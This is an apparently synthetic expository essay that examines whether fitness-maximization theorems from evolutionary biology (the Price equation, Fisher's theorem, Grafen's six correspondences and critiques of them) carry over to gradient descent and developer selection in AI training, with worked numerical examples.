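# Do Gradient Training and Developer Selection Meet the Assumptions of Fitness-Maximization Theorems?

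## Natural selection, model training and the question of fitness

Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits become more or less common in a population because their carriers leave more or fewer offspring than others. An organism's fitness is the number of surviving offspring it can expect to leave, relative to the population average. Biologists who study behavior often treat an animal as though it were trying to maximize that number. They can cite mathematical proofs that, under stated assumptions, connect changes in gene frequencies to the choices of an agent that maximizes fitness. Training also changes an AI system step by step, according to how well it does on some measure. Does anything comparable justify treating a trained AI system, or a group of them, the same way?

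According to Grafen (2008), in *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization*, empirical biologists have routinely assumed since the 1970s that selection leads organisms to act more or less as if maximizing their lifetime number of offspring. Most mathematical specialists, however, held that no definition of fitness makes this true in any useful sense. Grafen tried to justify the assumption with a series of proofs, including six correspondences between gene-frequency change and optimal behavior. Biologists still use the assumption, and Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, call it an "incredibly useful approximation", though biologists dispute which quantity organisms appear to maximize when relatives affect one another's reproduction. Andy Gardner and Grafen have also extended the argument to groups but, according to *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians*,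 only where competition within the group is negligible.

Some writers on AI already use the vocabulary of natural selection. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, expects a form of evolution to emerge as AI systems take over the design of their successors, and cites earlier authors who worry that selection among such systems could favor harmful traits. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes some motivations as "maximally fit". Fitness there means how well a pattern of computation inside a model, through the behavior it produces, secures its own influence over what the model does after release. The essay treats this as one pressure among several and says real systems probably won't reach the maximum. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that the account omits cultural processes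 and an AI system's own reflection, which might be the main cause of its motivations. Since fitness in this sense is not a count of offspring, whether the biologists' proofs apply to it depends on whether something in training plays the role that offspring play in the proofs.

### Lewontin's three conditions

Selection by itself requires very little. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave what Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, describes as perhaps the most commonly cited summary of its requirements. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, listed three:

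- Variation: the individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behavior.
- Differential fitness: individuals of different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates.
- Heredity: fitness correlates between parents and offspring, so that parents who leave many offspring tend to have offspring who do the same.

While all three conditions hold, the population evolves. Lewontin named no mechanism of inheritance, and cultural transmission would qualify as well as genes. The conditions also do not require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use will undergo selection if one divides faster. The individuals do not have to be organisms either. Lewontin described test-tube experiments in which an enzyme copied RNA molecules, with occasional errors. When the experimenters added a substance that inhibits copying, the original molecule took 4.1 minutes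 to double in number and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute. Since the three conditions can apply to molecules, they do not rule out AI models in advance.

The conditions guarantee change, but not that the change leads to the fittest possible type, or even to the fittest type already present. Sickle-cell anemia is the standard counterexample. A person with one copy of the sickle-cell gene variant has some protection against malaria, while a person with two copies has sickle-cell anemia. Where malaria is common, people with one copy are therefore the fittest. But when two such people have children, on average a quarter of the children receive two copies and a quarter receive none, so the population settles at a mixture and can never consist of the fittest type alone. Lewontin observed that at this kind of balance, fitness is no longer correlated between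 parent and offspring, so the heredity condition fails. Selection then stops changing the population, even though less fit types still appear in every generation.

Selection can even lower a population's average fitness. In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, Birch points to a 1964 model by Moran in which this happens when fitness depends on genes at two locations. Offspring receive a new combination of their parents' genes, and a gene that helped a parent can do harm when combined with different genes.

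### The Price equation

To see how much of a change selection accounts for, and how much comes from imperfect inheritance, biologists use an equation that George Price published in 1970. Let z be any trait that one can express as a number, and let w be fitness, scaled so that its average over the population is 1. Then

change in mean z = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

The selection term, Cov(w, z), is the covariance of fitness and trait. It is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. In the transmission term, E(w Δz), Δz is the difference between a parent's trait and the average trait of its offspring. The term averages this difference over all parents, giving more weight to parents with more offspring.

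*Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) derives the equation by first matching every offspring to one parent. A parent's fitness w is its offspring's share of the new population divided by its own share of the old one. With E denoting the average over parents, the mean trait is E(z) among parents and E(w(z + Δz)) among offspring. Subtracting the first from the second gives E(wz) − E(z) + E(w Δz). Because w averages 1, E(wz) − E(z) is the covariance of w and z.

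Suppose that half a population carries a trait (z = 1) and has fitness w = 1.2, while the other half lacks it (z = 0) and has fitness w = 0.8. The mean of z is 0.50. The mean of wz is 0.5 × 1.2 × 1, or 0.60, so the selection term is 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10. If offspring always match their parents, selection moves the mean of z from 0.50 to 0.60. A direct count gives the same answer, since among 100 parents, the 50 carriers leave 60 offspring and the other 50 leave 40.

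Now suppose that a tenth of the carriers' 60 offspring lack the trait, leaving 54 that have it. For carriers Δz is −0.1, so the transmission term is 0.5 × 1.2 × (−0.1) = −0.06, and the average ends at 0.54.

The Price equation is an identity that holds for any two collections whose members can be matched in this way, and it predicts nothing without the fitnesses and the rules of inheritance. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues have compared it to the footballer's remark that a team wins by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner accepts the comparison but thinks the remark is useful to anyone who does not yet know the aim of the game, since the equation provides a general definition of selection. That definition requires w to be a growth factor, the ratio of a lineage's later share of the population to its earlier share. This requirement matters a great deal for AI, because a covariance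 between a trait and some other number, such as a test score, is selection in this sense only if the scores determine which members leave descendants. Applying the equation to model training therefore requires identifying the things that reproduce, the population they belong to, the trait, and the growth factor.

### Fisher's theorem

If the trait z is fitness, the Price equation yields a result that Ronald Fisher published in 1930 as the fundamental theorem of natural selection. Harris derives its simplest form, in which there is no mutation and mean fitness rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by mean fitness. Fitness here must be the number of offspring per individual, because relative fitness averages 1 in every generation by definition, so its mean cannot rise.

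With the numbers above, suppose carriers leave 1.2 offspring each and non-carriers 0.8. The mean is 1.00. Every individual lies 0.2 from the mean, so the variance is 0.2² = 0.04, and the theorem gives a rise of 0.04 / 1.00 = 0.04. Direct calculation gives the same result, since the next generation is 60% carriers and 40% non-carriers, with a mean of 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.04. One generation later the mean is about 1.08. Even in the most favorable case, selection can only keep raising the mean toward 1.2, the fitness of the best type already present, because without mutation no better type enters the population.

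Mutation removes the guarantee. If a tenth of the carriers' offspring lose the trait, the mean reaches only 1.016. If a fifth lose it, carriers fall to 48% of the population and the mean drops to 0.992, even though carriers still leave 50% more offspring than everyone else. Harris explains that strong mutation can even let a moderately fit type displace a fitter one, when most of the fitter type's offspring mutate into types with low fitness and the moderate type's offspring remain viable. Experiments with viruses have confirmed this prediction.

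The simple form also assumes that each type's offspring count is fixed, which is seldom true in social life. In *The purpose of adaptation*, Gardner (2017) considers a population in which selfish individuals do better than their neighbors but make life harder for everybody. Using the same numbers as before, suppose the carriers are selfish and each rise of 0.1 in their frequency reduces every individual's offspring count by 0.1. After one generation, selection has raised the carriers' share to 60%, as the Price equation describes, but carriers now leave 1.1 offspring each and non-carriers 0.7, so the mean has fallen from 1.00 to 0.94.

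Biologists disagree about what this means for Fisher's theorem. Price proposed in 1972 that Fisher meant only the part of the change due to selection. In this example, that part is the rise of 0.04, and the theorem excludes the loss of 0.10 as a worsening of the environment. Gardner adopts this reading and takes it as the formal basis for saying that organisms look designed to maximize their fitness. Birch objects that the environment became worse because selection made selfish individuals more common, so selection caused the loss as much as the gain. This objection is hard to answer as a point about averages, but it doesn't refute Gardner's claim about direction, because the individuals who do best relative to their neighbors become more common whatever happens to the population as a whole.

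Even a proof that average fitness rises would not show that organisms maximize fitness. Grafen points out that the average is a property of the population, whereas a biologist explaining the shape of an eye or a choice of mate asks whether an individual does as well as it could with the options open to it. In the selfish population, each individual may do as well as it can while average fitness falls. To justify describing organisms as maximizers, a proof has to connect gene frequencies to the individual's options, and neither Lewontin's conditions nor Fisher's theorem does so.

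### Terms from model training

A modern AI model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these values.

The loss is a number that measures how badly the model does on its training data. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) describes training as tuning the model's parameters to minimize the loss. The usual method is gradient descent, in which a computer works out how the loss would respond to a slight change in each parameter, moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times.

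A reward is a score for what a model does. In a game, it can be positive for a win and negative for a loss, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. Good behavior from a language model is much harder to write down as a formula, so developers often ask people to compare pairs of responses, then train a separate model to predict those preferences and use its output as the reward.

A policy is the set of probabilities that a model will give each possible response or action. For a language model, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) defines it as the probability of a response y given a prompt x, written π(y|x). Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise the expected reward.

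A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. Developers can test it, release it, copy it or use it as the starting point for further training.

Three processes might play the role of natural selection in the proofs: gradient descent on a loss, reinforcement learning on a reward, and developer selection, in which people choose, directly or through tests they set, which checkpoint or variant to release, copy or train further.

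## How the proofs turn selection into maximization

The proofs join two kinds of mathematics that biologists had long used side by side. One tracks changes in gene frequencies, and the other describes an agent choosing the best of its options. Grafen connected them in *A First Formal Link between the Price Equation and an Optimization Program* (2002) for organisms that do not affect one another's reproduction, and published an elementary version in 2008. Both papers belong to his formal Darwinism project, an attempt to express mathematically Darwin's argument that inheritance and reproduction can produce the appearance of design.

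The Price equation alone cannot connect selection to maximization because, as Grafen points out, it contains nothing about the options open to an individual. The proofs therefore also need a model of how phenotypes (an organism's body and behavior) affect reproduction, and a formal description of choice.

### The population model

In Grafen's model, an individual's genotype determines its phenotype, and its phenotype and chance together determine how many offspring it leaves. Grafen doesn't restrict how genotype determines phenotype, so a trait may depend on one gene or on thousands that interact. But only three things can affect an individual's number of offspring: its own phenotype, its own luck (such as a lightning strike), and luck that affects the whole population (such as a hard winter). The rule that converts these into a number of offspring is the same for every individual and doesn't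 depend on other individuals' phenotypes.

To follow the genes, Grafen gives each individual a number p, the frequency of a particular gene within that individual. A person with one sickle-cell copy and one ordinary copy has p = 0.5. A weighted sum of several gene frequencies also works, so p can represent the inherited component of a trait such as height. Averaged over chance, the Price equation becomes

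expected change in mean p = Cov(w, p)

The transmission term disappears because Grafen assumes unbiased inheritance. A parent with one copy of a gene may pass it to more or fewer than half of its offspring, but these deviations average to zero.

Fitness, w, is an individual's number of offspring divided by the population average in the same circumstances, then averaged over all the circumstances that might occur. Averaging before dividing can rank types differently. Suppose good and bad years are equally likely, and the population averages 4 offspring per individual in a good year and 1 in a bad year. A rare bold type leaves 5 in good years and 0.8 in bad ones, an average of 2.9. A rare cautious type leaves 4 and 1.2, an average of 2.6. But the bold type's fitness is the average of 5/4 and 0.8/1, which is 1.025, while the cautious type's is the average of 4/4 and 1.2/1, which is 1.10. Selection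 favors the cautious type more strongly because an extra offspring makes up a larger share of the next generation when births are few.

### The optimization program

An optimization program, which Grafen borrows from economics, has three parts: a strategy x, a set X of possible strategies, and a maximand g(x) that assigns a number to each strategy. The problem is to choose the x in X that makes g(x) as large as possible. In a classic model of foraging, x is the time an animal spends in one food patch before moving to the next, X contains every possible length of stay, and g(x) is the rate at which the animal gains energy.

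Writing down a program does not imply that any animal solves it. Grafen considers this an advantage because biologists can then discuss the problem separately from whether a population has reached the solution.

In the 2002 version, a strategy can also be a rule for responding to information. A stag can't change the size of its skeleton after a rainy summer, but it may be able to change its daily feeding pattern, and X can include such constraints. Grafen observes that an organism solving this program behaves as if it were following a textbook's advice to statisticians on deciding under uncertainty.

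Grafen then builds the program out of the population model, with X as a set of phenotypes and fitness as the maximand. Because a program has a single decision-maker while a population has many members, he assumes that chance affects everyone alike, so that exchanging the luck of any two individuals leaves every outcome as probable as before. Lightning may kill one animal and spare another, but both must have run the same risk. In the 2002 paper, he calls this condition pairwise exchangeability. In a very large population, it ensures that everyone faces the same problem, so one program can represent them all.

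Two further definitions connect the program to gene frequencies. There is scope for selection if the expected change in some gene frequency is not zero, given the variation now present. There is potential for positive selection if some phenotype in X would tend to spread once introduced at low frequency.

### The six correspondences

Grafen proved four links in 2002. Gardner and Grafen, in *Capturing the superorganism*, divided them into six correspondences and gave short proofs for groups of genetically identical organisms. They found no mathematical difference in this respect between such a group and a single organism, so the same proofs work for individuals.

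Let W(x) be the expected number of offspring of an individual with phenotype x, W* the highest value for any phenotype in X, and W̄ the population average. If W̄ does not vary with chance, fitness is w = W(x)/W̄.

- I. If every individual is optimal, there is no scope for selection. Everyone has W(x) = W*, so everyone's fitness is 1, and a number that is the same for everyone has zero covariance with any gene.
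- II. If every individual is optimal, there is no potential for positive selection. When a variant makes up a fraction p of the population, its expected change is p(1 − p)(variant fitness − resident fitness). The residents already achieve W*, so the last bracket cannot be positive.
- III. If every individual is suboptimal to the same degree, there is no scope for selection. Everyone's fitness is again 1, and the covariance is again zero.
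- IV. If every individual is suboptimal to the same degree, there is potential for positive selection. X contains a better phenotype. Introduce a genotype that produces it, and the bracket in II becomes positive.
- V. If individuals differ in how well they do, there is scope for selection, and the expected change in every gene frequency equals its covariance with W(x)/W̄. This follows from substituting W(x)/W̄ for w in the Price equation.
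- VI. If there is neither scope for selection nor potential for positive selection, every individual is optimal. By V, individuals cannot differ in how well they do, so they are all optimal or all suboptimal to the same degree. IV rules out the second possibility.

The expression in II is the covariance between score and fitness when the variant is scored 1 and the residents 0. The mean score is p, and the mean of score times fitness is p × (variant fitness). Mean fitness is 1, so the covariance is p × (variant fitness − 1). Replacing the 1 with the formula for mean fitness, p × (variant fitness) + (1 − p) × (resident fitness), gives the expression in II.

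Suppose foragers can stay 5, 10 or 15 minutes in a patch and leave 2.0, 2.5 or 2.2 offspring respectively. If all of them stay 5 minutes, no gene frequency is expected to change (III). If 1% of them switch to 10 minutes, the average number of offspring becomes 2.005, and the variant's share rises to 0.01 × 2.5/2.005, or about 1.25% (IV). Once all of them stay 10 minutes, a 15-minute variant introduced at 1% falls to about 0.88% (II). In a population divided equally between 5 and 15 minutes, the 15-minute foragers rise to about 52.4% (V), even though 10 minutes would be better than either. V describes selection among the types present, which may not include the best one.

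Grafen aims to derive the connection between selection and maximization without assuming it, because he argues that only then do its limits become visible. He expects that readers who already think of animals as maximizers may find the connection obvious.

### The six assumptions

The proofs rest on six assumptions, and not every correspondence needs all of them.

1. The population consists of individuals that reproduce separately. All six correspondences need this, because the covariance compares the offspring of different individuals. In a population of one, the covariance is zero whatever that individual does.

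2. Offspring inherit differences between their parents without systematic bias. All six need this too, because otherwise the transmission term returns and can outweigh selection. Grafen leaves out mutation, and assumes that all the genes in question follow the same pattern of inheritance. In Grafen's view, a realistically small mutation rate is unlikely to disturb the results much.

3. Expected reproductive success is the only systematic cause of change in gene frequencies. All six need this. Everyone in the later population must descend from someone in the earlier one, so immigrants cannot change the frequencies. Random fluctuations are allowable because their expected effect is zero.

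4. For every phenotype in the strategy set, some genotype produces it. Only IV and VI need this assumption. Without it, a whole population could do equally badly while no available variant did better. Gardner and Grafen introduce a better genotype in their proof of IV, so they must suppose that one exists. The 2002 paper builds the assumption into a definition, since Grafen tests a phenotype by assigning it directly to some members of the population.

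5. An individual's fitness depends on its own phenotype, apart from a scaling common to all. All six proofs use this when they write fitness as W(x)/W̄. The common scaling allows for crowding: if a food shortage halves everyone's number of offspring, relative fitness stays the same. The assumption excludes social behavior and parental care. It also excludes frequency dependence, in which a phenotype's success relative to others depends on how common it is.

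6. All individuals share one maximand. I, II, IV and VI need this, while III and V do not. Imagine birds on a rich island and a poor one, where the best possible phenotype yields three offspring on the first and two on the second. Every bird may be doing as well as it can, yet genes that happen to be more common on the rich island will spread, contrary to I. III avoids the problem by stipulating that everyone achieves the same value, and V depends only on the values that individuals actually achieve. Grafen notes that his version of the assumption excludes cultural inheritance and differences in parental care, because individuals would then start life with different prospects.

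No species satisfies the whole list exactly. Gardner and Grafen acknowledge this for unbiased inheritance, and defend the theory of individual adaptation by its success in experiments and fieldwork. This defense is reasonable in biology, where the theory has been tested for decades, but it does not carry over to processes where the theory has not been tested.

### What the proofs leave open

None of the correspondences implies that a population will reach an optimum. Grafen writes that the results do not show when to expect optimal individuals, "nor even whether that is to be expected". He thinks they suggest that populations at equilibrium will often be at or near the optimum, but a proof would require further assumptions about how populations change over time.

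A population can also leave an optimum it has reached. In Grafen's example, some individuals carry two copies of gene A and others carry two copies of gene B. Both kinds have the best phenotype, but individuals with one copy of each would do worse. If the two kinds are equally common and mate at random, half of the next generation will have the mixed genotype. A and B each still make up 50% of the genes, as correspondence I implies, but half of the individuals are now suboptimal.

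Nor do the proofs show that the average number of offspring always rises. It can still fall, as it does in Moran's model.

Both gaps arise partly because the model covers a single step. The Price equation gives the expected change in the average of p, but it does not predict which genes will occur together in which offspring, so one cannot apply it repeatedly to simulate many generations. Biologists call this limitation dynamic insufficiency.

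### Four meanings of fitness maximization

Whether the correspondences justify talk of maximization depends on the meaning of the term. Birch distinguishes four claims:

| Quantity | At equilibrium | During change |
|---|---|---|
| Population's average number of offspring | MAX-A: an equilibrium is stable if and only if the average is at its maximum. | MAX-B: away from equilibrium, selection reliably pushes the average upward. |
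| Each individual's fitness | MAX-C: an equilibrium is stable if and only if every individual has the best feasible phenotype. | MAX-D: away from equilibrium, selection reliably pushes the population toward a state in which every individual has the best feasible phenotype. |

Grafen's maximand belongs to the individual, so his results could support only MAX-C or MAX-D. Birch argues that they establish neither.

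Correspondence VI resembles MAX-C, but the absence of scope and potential differs from a stable equilibrium. The sickle-cell population is at a stable equilibrium, but its members differ in fitness, and a gene that protected against malaria without causing anemia would spread. An equilibrium can therefore be stable without every individual being optimal. Conversely, every individual can be optimal in a population that is not at equilibrium. Suppose instead that A and B together produce the best phenotype, and that everyone has one copy of each. No one differs in fitness and no better phenotype exists, so there is neither scope nor potential. Yet if they mate at random, half of the next generation will have two copies of the same gene and fall below the optimum.

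In place of MAX-C, Birch finds support for a weaker principle, which he labels MAX-C**. According to MAX-C**, a population in a world without mutation or biased inheritance has neither scope nor potential for selection if and only if every individual has the best feasible phenotype. This principle combines I, II and VI. Birch doubts its value to field biologists, who want to know what populations look like at equilibrium.

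One possible defense is the biologist Peter Hammerstein's "streetcar theory", which compares an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops before its final one. Sickle-cell anemia would be a temporary stop, which lasts until a mutation provides protection without the disease. Birch replies that the argument only works if the environment stays the same for long enough and the genetic obstacles can be overcome, and theory cannot establish either. The streetcar theory is also hard to combine with Grafen's proofs, which exclude mutation. Potential for positive selection refers to hypothetical variants, but nothing in the model produces them.

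MAX-D faces a different difficulty because it requires changes to build up over generations, while V gives the direction of change over only one. In populations that resemble a game of rock-paper-scissors, each type replaces one rival and loses to another, so the population can cycle forever. Such cases violate assumption 5. Gardner and John Welch have proposed treating the current mix of types as part of the environment that everyone shares. Fitness then depends on an individual's own phenotype in a given environment, as the proofs require, but the best phenotype changes as the mix changes. Correspondence V can therefore hold in every generation without the population approaching a lasting optimum.

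Grafen raised the genetic counterexamples himself, so the disagreement is about how much they matter. In 2002, he suggested that natural selection designs organisms by changing gene frequencies, and that mating and the shuffling of genes, though important, contribute nothing to design. He later wrote of "a very general expectation of something close to fitness maximization", which Birch considers an overstatement. Birch has the stronger argument, because an expectation about where populations end up must account for everything that changes them, including processes that contribute nothing to design.

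### The dispute over the links' value

The philosophers Okasha and Paternotte (2014) had similar doubts and asked, in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, whether the proofs help the biologists Grafen intended them for. Biologists who study behavior assume that a wide range of phenotypes is available and that genetics will not prevent the best one from taking over. Grafen's results hold whether or not either assumption is true. His strategy set can contain as few as two phenotypes, and his correspondences hold even in the sickle-cell case. They would therefore remain true even if genetic obstacles were everywhere and organisms were seldom optimal.

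Grafen described such obstacles as exceptional. Okasha and Paternotte ask how he knows, given that interactions between genes are common. The success of research that assumes optimality may well show that serious obstacles are rare, but then the justification for the assumption comes from that success, not from the proofs. In *The inclusive fitness controversy*, Birch similarly distinguishes the research method of looking for design from the claim that nature reliably produces it, and the method can be worthwhile even if the claim is false.

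Grafen also suggested that behavioral biologists might need the links to hold only "substantively". A link holds substantively when its "if" part is true, and "trivially" when its "if" part is false. Okasha and Paternotte show that this distinction cannot separate ordinary cases from exceptional ones. In any population, the individuals are all optimal, all equally suboptimal, or different in how well they do. Exactly one of these conditions is true, so two of the three links that begin with them always hold trivially.

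Okasha and Paternotte also note that correspondence V implies scope for selection whenever individuals differ in fitness, even at the sickle-cell equilibrium, where they differ but no gene frequency is changing. Grafen explained to them that he counts every possible gene, including genes that nobody carries. A made-up genetic score equal to each person's fitness would have a positive covariance with fitness, so there is scope for selection. This makes V consistent with the sickle-cell case, but "no scope for selection" now means that everyone has equal fitness, which a biologist could not establish just by observing that gene frequencies had stopped changing.

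They do think the results are useful as a set of axioms that any definition of fitness should satisfy. V determines the maximand up to an additive constant. If two quantities, F and G, both satisfied V, their difference, F − G, would have zero covariance with every possible genetic score, including a score equal to F − G itself. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance, so F − G would have zero variance and would therefore be constant.

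Responding to commentaries on *The formal darwinism project in outline*, Grafen welcomed the reading of his project as a set of axioms for fitness. He admitted to some overselling but emphatically rejected all claims of substantive technical error. He left open whether an optimization program is the right way to represent design.

The biologists Lehmann and Rousset (2014), in *Fitness, inclusive fitness, and optimization*, accept Grafen's result for organisms that do not interact. They say it justifies earlier optimality models in more detail, and identifies the candidate endpoints of evolution if one ignores genetic constraints. Their objections concern his 2006 extension to social behavior, which relaxes assumption 5. In that extension, the quantity maximized is inclusive fitness, which also counts an individual's effects on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by how closely related they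 are.

According to Lehmann and Rousset, the extension works only if costs and benefits add up. Let z be how much an individual helps, c(z) the cost to its own reproduction, b(z) the benefit to a neighbor and R their relatedness. If the effects add, individuals at an evolutionary endpoint behave as if maximizing −c(z) + R b(z). But effects often multiply. In one of their models, z is the probability that an individual sacrifices itself, and a neighbor's help benefits only those that have not done so. Individuals still appear to maximize a combination of logarithms, but it has no clear biological meaning.

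Lehmann and Rousset also question how Grafen tests whether a new behavior would spread. As they read his formula, he changes one individual's behavior and counts only the effect on that individual's own reproduction. But a gene for helping would also change the behavior of those of the individual's relatives who carry it, and their help is part of why such a gene can spread. Relatedness is also a problem because it depends on how genes are currently distributed, which a dynamically insufficient model does not predict. The maximand may therefore differ between populations, and the model does not predict which populations are likely to occur.

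Grafen had already defended dynamic insufficiency in 2008. He argued that his results are exact within their scope and that any fuller account of the genetics would have to agree with them. They also use information that biologists can hope to collect, since counting an animal's offspring is feasible but recording the genomes of all parents and offspring usually is not. This defense is good when animals do not interact, but it is less convincing for social behavior, where the missing information affects the maximand.

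Without social interaction, we can say when selection leads to an optimum. The sickle-cell equilibrium and the all-AB population both depend on sexual reproduction, which separates and recombines the parents' genes. If parents instead pass on exact copies of their genotype, the best type produces only its own kind. Lehmann and Rousset note that in the simplest case without social interaction, a gene's frequency p changes by p(1 − p)s, where s is a constant. The sign of s is the same at every frequency, so a variant that tends to spread when rare will tend to keep spreading until it has replaced the residents. A series of such replacements ends at the best phenotype in X if that phenotype eventually appears and is not lost by chance while rare, and if the environment stays the same throughout. The six correspondences do not guarantee any of these conditions.

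## Gradient descent: improvement without a reproducing population

A neural network in training resembles an asexual population in that each version replaces the last and usually does better. But the versions never compete, because at every step a computer calculates how to improve the current version and then overwrites it.

Suppose that a network has only one parameter, θ. One step of gradient descent is

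θ_new = θ − η × slope

The slope is the rate at which the loss rises as θ increases. The learning rate, η, is a small positive number that developers choose.

For example, the loss L(θ) = (θ² − 1)² + 0.3θ has two valleys with a hill between them. The right-hand valley has its floor near θ = 0.96, where the loss is about 0.29. The left-hand valley is deeper, with its floor near θ = −1.04 and a loss of about −0.31. At θ = 2 the slope is 24.3, so with η = 0.01, one step moves the network to 2 − 0.01 × 24.3 = 1.757, and the loss falls from 9.60 to about 4.88. Further small steps bring the network to rest near 0.96, so it never reaches the deeper valley.

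### One network in the Price equation

The Price equation can describe this step if the network before the step counts as a parent and the network after it as the parent's only offspring. Relative fitness w is 1 and the selection term is zero, as in any population of one. The transmission term is w Δθ = 1 × (−0.243), which is the entire change.

Grafen's proofs assume that the transmission term has no systematic part, meaning that offspring don't tend to differ from their parents in any particular direction. In gradient descent, all change comes from such systematic differences, because each step makes the offspring differ from its parent in a direction calculated to reduce the loss. The biological equivalent would be a bacterium whose daughter cells always received the mutations that would help them most.

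Developers usually estimate the slope from a random batch of training data, which makes the steps noisy. The assumption is still not met, because the noisy steps average out to a move down the slope. Developers can also run copies of the network on many machines and average their gradients, but the copies are identical, so there is still no covariance.

Kruijssen (2026) similarly argues in *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* that heritable variation "is not naturally present in modern AI systems" and that a single model cannot generate it. Kruijssen creates variation by randomly changing the parameters of many models, then gives more weight to the outputs of those that have recently been most accurate. The random changes make the average model worse. But in simulations of simple prediction tasks whose rules changed unpredictably, the altered group contained the best model after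 about 80% of the rule changes. Kruijssen also proves that random changes to a fully trained model cannot be expected to help when the rules stay fixed.

Gradient descent and natural selection may still be mathematically related even though the covariance is zero. The division between selection and transmission depends on what one counts as an individual, and the gradient might count as selection under a different description of the same step.

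### Frank's force-metric-bias law

Steven Frank, an evolutionary biologist, offers such a description. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, argues that natural selection, gradient descent and most other learning algorithms share one structure:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

The force, f, is usually the slope of performance, which for a network means the slope of −L. The metric, M, determines how far a given force moves the parameters in each direction. The bias, b, covers other systematic changes, such as momentum from earlier steps, and ξ is random noise that averages zero. Frank derives the law from the Price equation in six steps:

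1. Take a population of alternative parameter values, each with some share of the total, and apply the Price equation to their mean.
2. Let w be the growth factor of each alternative's share.
3. Fit a straight line to w as a function of θ, and call its slope f. The errors around a least-squares line are uncorrelated with θ, so Cov(w, θ) = f × Var(θ). In the earlier example of a trait with z = 1 or 0 and w = 1.2 or 0.8, the slope is 0.4 and the variance is 0.25, which gives the selection term of 0.10. With many parameters, f becomes a list of slopes and the variance becomes M, a table of variances and covariances.
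4. Rewrite the transmission term, E(w Δθ), as Cov(w, Δθ) + E(Δθ), and call it b.
5. Add the noise, ξ.
6. Let the population shrink toward a single point. The line through the scattered alternatives becomes the tangent at that point, so f becomes the gradient. The variances shrink to zero, and Frank replaces the covariance matrix with a metric that comes from elsewhere, such as the curvature of the performance surface.

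Frank justifies the replacement by noting that M, f, b and ξ are enough to calculate the new parameters, without further information about the population's shares. Gradient descent is then the case in which M multiplies the force by η in every direction. Newton's method, another way of finding a minimum, takes longer steps where the surface curves gently and shorter ones where it curves sharply. Adam, a popular refinement of gradient descent, adjusts the metric during training and adds momentum as a bias.

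Under suitable definitions of distance, selection and gradient descent also both take the step that gains the most performance for its length. For a small step, the gain is the force multiplied by the movement it produces. When the trait is fitness, this product is the variance in fitness, as in Fisher's theorem. For gradient descent, it is η × slope². In the example, this predicts that the first step will reduce the loss by 0.01 × 24.3², or about 5.9. The actual reduction is only 4.7 because the slope flattens along the way.

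But step 6 no longer has a population. If a population's variance falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 while f stays the same, its response to selection falls to a hundredth of what it was, and at zero variance it doesn't respond at all. A single network has zero variance and still moves, because developers have chosen a learning rate above zero. Frank acknowledges this difference. In biology, natural processes determine the covariance matrix, and selection cannot move a population in a promising direction if no individuals vary in that direction, whereas in an algorithm people can choose a metric that allows the move.

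Frank also describes the law as "simply a notational partition" of change, valuable because it shows what different fields have in common. It does show this, and it explains why mathematical tools transfer so easily between evolutionary biology and machine learning. But it cannot extend Grafen's theorems to a single network trained by gradient descent, because the theorems depend on differences between individuals and on unbiased inheritance, and such a network has neither.

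### Deriving optimizers from a population

Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, calls Frank's law "taxonomic rather than generative", meaning that we can use it to classify the parts of an algorithm but not to determine which evolutionary process, if any, would produce that algorithm. Grimmer therefore starts with a population and derives optimizers from it.

The population is asexual, and each genotype is a list of numbers, like a network's parameters. In each generation, selection multiplies the number of individuals with each genotype by that genotype's fitness. Mutation then adds random noise with variance μ² to every number. The loss corresponds to the negative logarithm of fitness, so a lower loss means a higher fitness. If the genotypes form a sufficiently narrow bell curve, their mean changes by

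variance × slope of log fitness

Selection moves a population's mean by its variance × slope, which is a step of gradient descent with the variance as the learning rate. Grimmer illustrates this with the descendants of a single individual. They have no variance at first, so selection cannot move their mean. After one round of mutation their variance is μ², and selection moves the mean by μ² × slope. In the next generation, it moves the mean by 2μ² × slope.

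The variance would eventually become too large for the formula. To prevent this, Grimmer follows only a randomly chosen part of the population from each generation to the next. The random choice shifts the mean, which produces genetic drift, and the amount of drift must satisfy

noise variance = μ² − change in learning rate

A constant learning rate therefore requires noise with variance μ² at every step, and a falling one requires a larger variance. The learning rate cannot rise by more than μ² in one step, because the noise variance cannot be negative.

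Grimmer's derivation requires several assumptions:

- Reproduction is asexual, and a genotype's fitness does not depend on how common it is.
- Mutation is blind and follows the same bell curve in every direction.
- The part of the population being followed is narrow compared with the curvature of the log-fitness surface.
- The noise follows the formula above.
- After the first step, the learning rate does not depend on the slope at the current point.

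Ordinary training often violates these assumptions. Adam's momentum can keep changing a network's weights where the slope is zero, whereas a population without fitness differences can change only by drift. Grimmer therefore has to alter Adam so that past gradients only amplify the current one. The narrowness assumption can also be a drawback. In a test with a steep, curving ridge, plain gradient ascent could use a variance of only about 0.000003, while mutation had a variance of 0.0001. The lineage mostly wandered at random.

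Noise-free gradient descent would correspond to a lineage without mutation, but Grimmer notes that such a lineage loses variance near a fitness peak. By Grimmer's formula, a variance of 0.01 at the floor of the example's right-hand valley would fall to about 0.0012 after 100 generations. The lineage's steps would shrink as its variance fell, whereas a learning rate of 0.01 stays constant unless developers change it.

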